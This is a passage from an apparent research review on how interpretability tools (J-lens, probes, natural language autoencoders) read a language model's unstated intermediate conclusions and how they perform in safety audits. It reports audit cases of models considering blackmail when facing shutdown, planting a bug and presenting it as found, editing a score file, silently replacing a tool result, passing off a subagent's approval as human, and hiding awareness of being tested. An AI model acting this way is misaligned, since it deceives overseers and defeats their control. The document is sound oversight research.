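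Greenblatt published ten three-hop questions that Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly and ten that it answered wrongly, and saw no strong pattern in them. The Oscar questions suggest one, however. Gemini correctly answered four of the five that identify the award by the year of the film's release, but none of the four that identify it by the number of the ceremony, such as "the 17th Academy Awards". Texts more often identify an Oscar by its year, so the difference fits the wording explanation. Nine questions are too few to establish this, especially since the pattern was found by looking through the lists afterwards.

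Larger samples show that wording matters even when the facts stay the same. Shi tested Qwen2.5-7B on 213 chains. The model got 51% right when they were written as sentences to complete but only 40% when they were written as questions. Both versions used the same bridge entities, so neither the entities nor their frequency in training can explain the gap.

The language of the question also affects the result. Kim and colleagues asked two-hop questions in five languages, always keeping the head entity's name in English. Among questions whose facts it could recall in the same language, Qwen 2.5 72B answered 41% correctly in English, 30% in Chinese and 25% in Spanish. Llama 3.1 70B varied less, from 30% in Chinese to 35% in English. The models could recall different facts in each language, so the set of questions also differed, which may explain part of these differences.

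A further experiment avoids this problem by using questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. Kim and colleagues identified attention heads that contribute when the model has to infer the bridge entity but contribute less when the prompt names it. In the best result, amplifying the heads shared by all five languages corrected 51.7% of these failures without any training. In those cases, the model had both facts, and strengthening the connection between them was enough. This suggests that wording can make a question harder without making either fact unavailable.

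### Whether numbers are harder to use than names

Models may represent numbers in a form that later lookups cannot use as easily as the form for names. The swaps on Claude suggest this, since they worked well for countries but never for number words. However, models can probably use numbers as bridges in some cases, because Gemini 3 Pro, with filler, answered 60% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, most of which had numbers as bridges. This rate might be higher than the 5% for years because the models were better, the second facts were different, or years differ from smaller numbers.

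Greenblatt also compared two tasks that both start by adding two recalled numbers. In the first, the model has to give the sum, such as uranium's atomic number plus Leonhard Euler's age at death. In the second, it has to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum. For example, Euler's age at death (76) plus the number of faces on a cube (6) is 82, the atomic number of lead.

| Model | Give the sum | Name the element |
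|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with the problem repeated | 86% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 89% | 36% |

Both models can usually recall the two numbers and add them, so the difficulty is in using the sum to look up another fact. The sum may be represented in a way that doesn't suit this lookup. It is at least as plausible that the sum becomes available too late in the network, or that the models are better at going from an element to its atomic number than the reverse, because text usually names the element first.

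The results for Gemini somewhat favour the timing explanation. It answered 60% of the ordinary two-hop questions, where it usually recalled the number needed for the second lookup directly, but only 36% of the questions where it first had to compute that number. A problem with the format of numbers should affect both kinds of question, while a problem with timing should be worse when the number takes longer to produce. The two sets also differ in their second facts, so a cleaner comparison would ask for the same elements in both, once from a single recalled number and once from a sum.

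## Reading unstated intermediate conclusions, and their use in audits

Researchers know the bridge entity of a two-hop question in advance, so they can measure how often a tool recovers a conclusion that a model reaches but does not write. Auditors want to use the same tools when nobody knows the conclusion in advance, for example to find out whether a model has inferred that it is being tested.

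### How often lenses recover a known intermediate step

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts. One set contains two-hop questions, and others cover arithmetic, rhymes, misspelled words and antonyms in other languages. In each prompt, the model has to work out a single-token word that appears neither in the prompt nor in the predicted output. The researchers chose one token position per prompt and counted a hit if the word was among the lens's top k tokens there at any layer. They combined the hit rates for different values of k into one score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the word first.

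The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, but its lead over the logit lens on two-hop questions was modest. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in two of the sets, where the next token at the chosen position is only a full stop or a line break. The lenses differed more clearly in an intervention on the two-hop questions, where removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate word changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector for the same word.

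The J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which matters when interpreting a negative result on GPT-2. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested, even after the author recomputed the J-lens from 150 text sequences instead of 30. The J-lens isn't meant for ranking final answers, but the post reports that it also lost on the task where its own theory predicts it should win.

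The scores on the six sets count only hits, so a lens that listed "France" on every prompt would be right whenever the bridge was France and would not be penalized for listing it on the other questions. In other experiments that give some idea of the false alarms, Gurnee and colleagues told models to think about something, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence. Without this instruction, the target word almost never reached the top of the J-lens's list. But merely mentioning the target somewhere in the prompt put it there almost as often as the instruction did, so a word in the readout may come from the prompt's text rather than from a conclusion the model reached.

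In another task, models had to count the characters in a line silently. When the J-lens's top token in Claude Opus 4.5 was a number, it was the correct one in only 14 to 56% of cases, depending on the wording of the instruction. Some of these errors are probably miscounts by the model, since counting characters is hard. The template lens, which covers whole words, ranked a small set of words highly on many transcripts where they had no apparent relevance, and the researchers had to filter them out.

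### The written bridge and the detected bridge

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) checked whether the bridge entity a model writes in its reasoning matches the one a probe detects in its hidden states. They gave three models questions from TwoHopFact, the dataset of Yang and colleagues, and told them to state the bridge before answering. The probe was trained on single-fact questions to predict the first token of the answer from the hidden state at the end of the entity's name. Hong and colleagues applied it to the head entity in both the question and the first written step, and counted the bridge as detected if the probe found it in either place.

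| Model | Written and detected | Detected only | Written only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 17.5% | 32.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.1% | 0.1% | 42.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.4% | 0.0% | 54.3% | 29.3% |

The "written only" column also includes cases where the model wrote a wrong bridge that the probe did not detect either. The "neither" column also includes cases where the model wrote a wrong bridge that the probe did detect.

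Hong and colleagues go too far in interpreting the large "written only" column as a sign of shortcuts, in which the model names a bridge that it does not recall internally. A model that writes "Justin Bieber" as the spouse of Hailey Bieber must have produced the name somewhere in the network, at the latest just before writing it. If the probe finds nothing at the end of "Hailey Bieber", the name may be present at a different token or layer. Detecting the bridge was also easier than detecting a purely latent step, because one of the probe's two positions lies in the written reasoning, a word or two before the bridge's name.

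Detections are more informative in Qwen and Gemma, where nearly every detected bridge also appeared in the text. In Llama, whether the probe detected the bridge seems unrelated to whether the text named it. The probe detected the bridge in 29.7% of cases and the text counted as naming it in 44.2%, so by chance both would happen in 13.1% of cases, slightly more than the 12.2% observed. Some detections of bridges that Llama didn't write may still be real. For a question about the developer of the game *Plane Crazy*, Llama wrote "PopCap Games", while the probe detected the correct developer, InnerWorkings.

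Hong and colleagues ran two checks on the probe. A tuned lens gave the same result as the probe on 86 to 92% of questions, but they note that most of this agreement comes from questions where both tools found nothing. For the second check, they took cases where training had brought the text and the probe into agreement, and replaced the bridge's hidden state with one from another question. This changed the output in 61% of these cases before the training and 65% after it. But they counted any change in the output, including changes that could result from simply damaging the hidden state.

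The training rewarded models for reasoning that agreed with the probe. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best method raised Qwen's score from 0.51 to 0.71 and left its accuracy almost unchanged. The most common shift in Qwen, seen in 21% of questions, was from "written only" to "neither". Hong and colleagues conclude that the model stopped writing steps it had not performed. But where the probe missed a step the model had performed, the same reward would train the model to leave out a true statement.

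### Searching without a known target

A tool that works well on known bridges can do poorly in an open search. Suppose a lens shows the bridge entity among its top ten tokens, at one or more of 25 layers, for 80% of questions, and any particular unrelated word for 0.1%. A researcher who checks only for the known bridge is then 800 times as likely to get a hit as one who checks for a particular unrelated word.

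An auditor who does not know the bridge entity has to consider the whole vocabulary, say 100,000 tokens. For each question, the lens then flags about 100 unrelated tokens (0.1% of 100,000) and, on average, 0.8 correct ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged tokens are the bridge entity, although the lens and its error rates are unchanged.

Real lists are easier to use because related words tend to appear together and a reader can ignore obvious fragments. In the filler-token experiments of Brauer and colleagues, a second language model could usually name the unstated bridge from such a list, but every answer was a city or a chemical element. An audit may cover any subject, and reading a 5,000-token transcript at 25 layers produces 1.25 million entries in top-ten lists, some of which will look suspicious by chance.

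### Audits with the J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to six scenarios from audits of Anthropic's models and to two models trained to misbehave.

| Case | Words in the lens | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive | fake, fictional | The model often wrote that this was a test; removing such words changed its behaviour |
| Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results | fake, injection, fraud | It left the results out of its reply |
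| Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug | panic, fake | It inserted a bug and presented it as found |
| Opus 4.6 had to improve a performance score | manipulation, realistic | It edited the score file |
| Opus 4.6 got a wrong result from a tool | hiding, secret | It replaced the result without saying so |
| Opus 4.6 needed approval for an action | fake, fraud | It used a subagent's approval as if a human had given it |
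| Model trained to cheat on coding tasks | fake, secretly, trick | A comparison model showed almost none of these words |
| Model trained to please biased reward models | reward, bias | A comparison model showed neither word |

The blackmail case has the strongest support. Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut the assistant down that day. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to six versions of this scenario and, from the tokens it returned, picked 28 that suggest an artificial situation, such as "fictional" and "simulation". They then removed the J-lens vectors for these tokens in the middle layers and ran each version 30 times. The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

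The fall to 3% partly follows from the method, because J-lens vectors are directions that make the model write particular words. The blackmail attempts are better evidence, since none of the removed vectors refers to blackmail. They suggest that recognising the test contributed to the model's good behaviour, although it still declined to attempt blackmail in 93% of runs. The experiment compares removal only with no removal, so it does not show how many attempts there would have been if 28 unrelated vectors had been removed.

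A feature from a separately trained dictionary offers some further support. It activates most strongly on technical prose, but the J-lens associates it with "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". With the feature suppressed, the model called the blackmail scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

In the Opus cases, the main evidence for the readings is that the model did plant a bug and edit a score file. This makes the readings plausible, but an auditor could have discovered both acts from the transcript. The lens adds information when a suspicious word appears before the act. In the bug case, "fake" appeared on the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. Gurnee and colleagues did not test in these cases whether removing such a word would have changed what the model did next.

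The deliberately trained models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers knew what the training had taught them and could give the same prompts to a model without that training. For the coding model, researchers used 40 ordinary programming requests and counted words related to deception. These words were already common after the model had read documents describing ways to cheat, before it had practised cheating through reinforcement learning. They can therefore indicate either that a model has learned about a behaviour or that it is about to engage in it.

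In the other trained model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top tokens even on requests such as multiplying 17 by 23, while neither word appeared with the logit lens. But Gurnee and colleagues knew the hidden objective and looked for these two words. An auditor who didn't know the objective might have overlooked them among ordinary tokens such as "chat" and "assistant".

### Natural language autoencoders

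A list of single tokens cannot express a belief such as "the user is probably testing me". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes hidden states in ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models:

h → verbalizer → description → reconstructor → ĥ

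The verbalizer turns a hidden state h into a description, and the reconstructor, which sees only the description, turns it back into a hidden state ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to bring ĥ close to h. The idea is that the reconstruction can succeed only if the description contains what is in the hidden state.

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that the NLAs revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Such a belief resembles a bridge entity because the model infers it from the prompt and may use it without writing it down. However, the researchers had no known correct answer to compare it with, so they needed indirect checks.

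Gurnee and colleagues repeated three of these checks with a simple J-lens score. It is the average log probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words:

- Steering: Adding a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations raised the score on all six groups of evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the score.
- Rewriting: Making evaluation prompts read more like real use lowered the average score on all eleven groups tested, significantly so on eight.
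- Real use: Twelve of sixteen evaluations scored higher than real coding sessions with Claude, but only ten scored higher than real chat conversations.

The steering result shows that the score follows a related internal direction. The other two results are less specific because the texts themselves differ. Someone who read only the prompts would also find the original evaluations more artificial than the rewritten ones.

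Researchers could also check the J-lens score and the NLA against each other. Of roughly 94,000 positions at the start of Opus 4.6's turns, the NLA method flagged 198 (0.2%) as showing unstated awareness of an evaluation. Gurnee and colleagues compared all 198 with 594 unflagged ones. In a random pair of one flagged and one unflagged position, the flagged one has the higher J-lens score 85% of the time.

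That is good agreement between two different tools, but the score would make a poor alarm because so few positions are flagged. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that 5% of the unflagged positions exceed would catch about 44% of the flagged ones. Over all 94,000 positions, it would produce about 86 hits and 4,700 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the alarms would be at positions the NLA flagged. Some of the false alarms might be cases the NLA missed, but neither tool can determine whether they are.

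In a further test, an AI agent investigated six transcripts and judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented internally. It could query one of three tools: the J-lens, an NLA or dictionary features. With the J-lens, it did about as well as with the NLA on four transcripts and much worse on two. The correct answers came from the NLA study itself, so the comparison favours the NLA. The agent was not tested with the transcripts alone, so it is unclear how much any of the tools contributed.

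One disputed claim concerns a user who writes in English about drinking vodka late at night and gets an answer in Russian. According to the NLA evidence, the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing related to Russia at those earlier tokens. The benchmark counts this as a failure of the J-lens, but the NLA's description could be wrong instead.

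A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can also reconstruct a model's hidden states accurately from false descriptions. NLA training starts from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers replaced these with entirely implausible guesses for Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting NLA reconstructed hidden states almost as accurately as one trained from plausible guesses, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The verbalizer and reconstructor had apparently learned to use false statements as a code. NLAs normally start from sensible guesses, but an auditor could not tell from the reconstruction score alone which of their statements are false.

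Gurnee and colleagues propose a variant, the oracle lens, that leaves less room for such a code. They train the reconstructor in advance to turn phrases into template lens vectors and then keep it fixed, so it cannot adapt to unsupported details in the verbalizer's output. The reconstruction must also be a weighted sum of these vectors. On the blackmail transcript, the oracle lens produced phrases such as "personal leverage over him". It accounted for 31% of the variance in the hidden states (after rescaling), less than an NLA does. It is expected to produce fewer unsupported details, but this has not yet been shown.

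### Whether the description adds anything to the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, by Li and colleagues, argues that a verbalizer, a model that describes another model's hidden states in words, can give a true description that reveals nothing about the model under study. The verbalizer may recover the prompt from the hidden states and answer from its own knowledge. Such an answer would not convey what the paper calls privileged information, which one can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

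Patchscopes did worse than the same models given only the original text and the question. Li and colleagues also tested a method that fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about hidden states. It averaged 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.61 for Ministral 8B, which was also no better than using the text alone.

Another experiment showed that the hidden states contain enough of the prompt to make this explanation possible. Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the hidden states that the text had produced. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, which also averaged 0.64. This does not prove that verbalizers work this way.

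The objection applies to a model's beliefs about being evaluated. If a prompt is obviously contrived, a verbalizer that recovers its content may itself infer that the prompt is a test and attribute this inference to the model. Li and colleagues did not test NLAs in these experiments, but an NLA's verbalizer is also a language model with its own knowledge.

The J-lens avoids half of the problem because it uses no second model that could add knowledge to the token list. But the list can still repeat the prompt, and whoever interprets it usually knows the transcript.

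A better test is to give the same text to two models that should react differently. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, a user says they took Tylenol and their pain is gone. When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the J-lens on the finished Claude model showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model was still processing the message. When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, it showed "safe". On the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, the J-lens showed words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses. The text alone cannot explain this difference. The comparisons with the deliberately trained models have the same advantage.

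Two-hop questions would allow a similar test for verbalizers. Researchers could train a model to believe that an invented singer recorded "Superstition", ask it for the singer's mother, and have a verbalizer without that training describe the hidden states. If the description named the invented singer, the name could have come only from the model under study. If it named Stevie Wonder, the verbalizer had probably used its own knowledge, as often happened in Li and colleagues' tests where the verbalizer's knowledge differed from the model's.

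### From bridge entities to safety-relevant conclusions

There is also some evidence that models use what the tools read when it is a decision rather than a fact. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed a model its earlier choices between A and B, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch. The J-lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch", depending on the outcome. Swapping these representations reversed the model's choice in both directions. So an unstated decision can work much like a bridge entity, at least when the prompt states the options.

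Most audit readings have not passed a test of this kind. jaisood points out in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome* that a single run cannot show what the model would have said without a given influence. Finding out requires a second run with the influence removed, as in the blackmail experiment.

Auditors also have to assume what a word refers to. A two-hop question itself determines the role of "spider". The word "fake" appeared in the J-lens when Sonnet 4.5 was in an artificial scenario, when Opus 4.5 read false search results and when Opus 4.6 was about to invent a bug. The first two could be signs of good judgement and the third of deception, but the lens shows only the word, so the auditor infers the difference from the transcript. NLAs can produce a sentence describing such relations, but auditors then have to verify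 that sentence.

The least justified step in an audit is to take reassurance from a readout that shows nothing suspicious. Probes and lenses miss many bridge entities that models have been shown to use, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not pass through the representations that the J-lens detects. A model's awareness of a test could also take a form that no single word captures.

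A blind audit would measure both kinds of error. Auditors would receive several models, only some with a hidden objective, and would have to identify which had been altered and how. The model trained to please biased reward models comes from a study in which teams searched for its objective without being told what it was. Repeating that study with a J-lens or an NLA, and including unaltered models, would show how often auditors using these tools reach the right conclusion and how often they wrongly flag an unaltered model.
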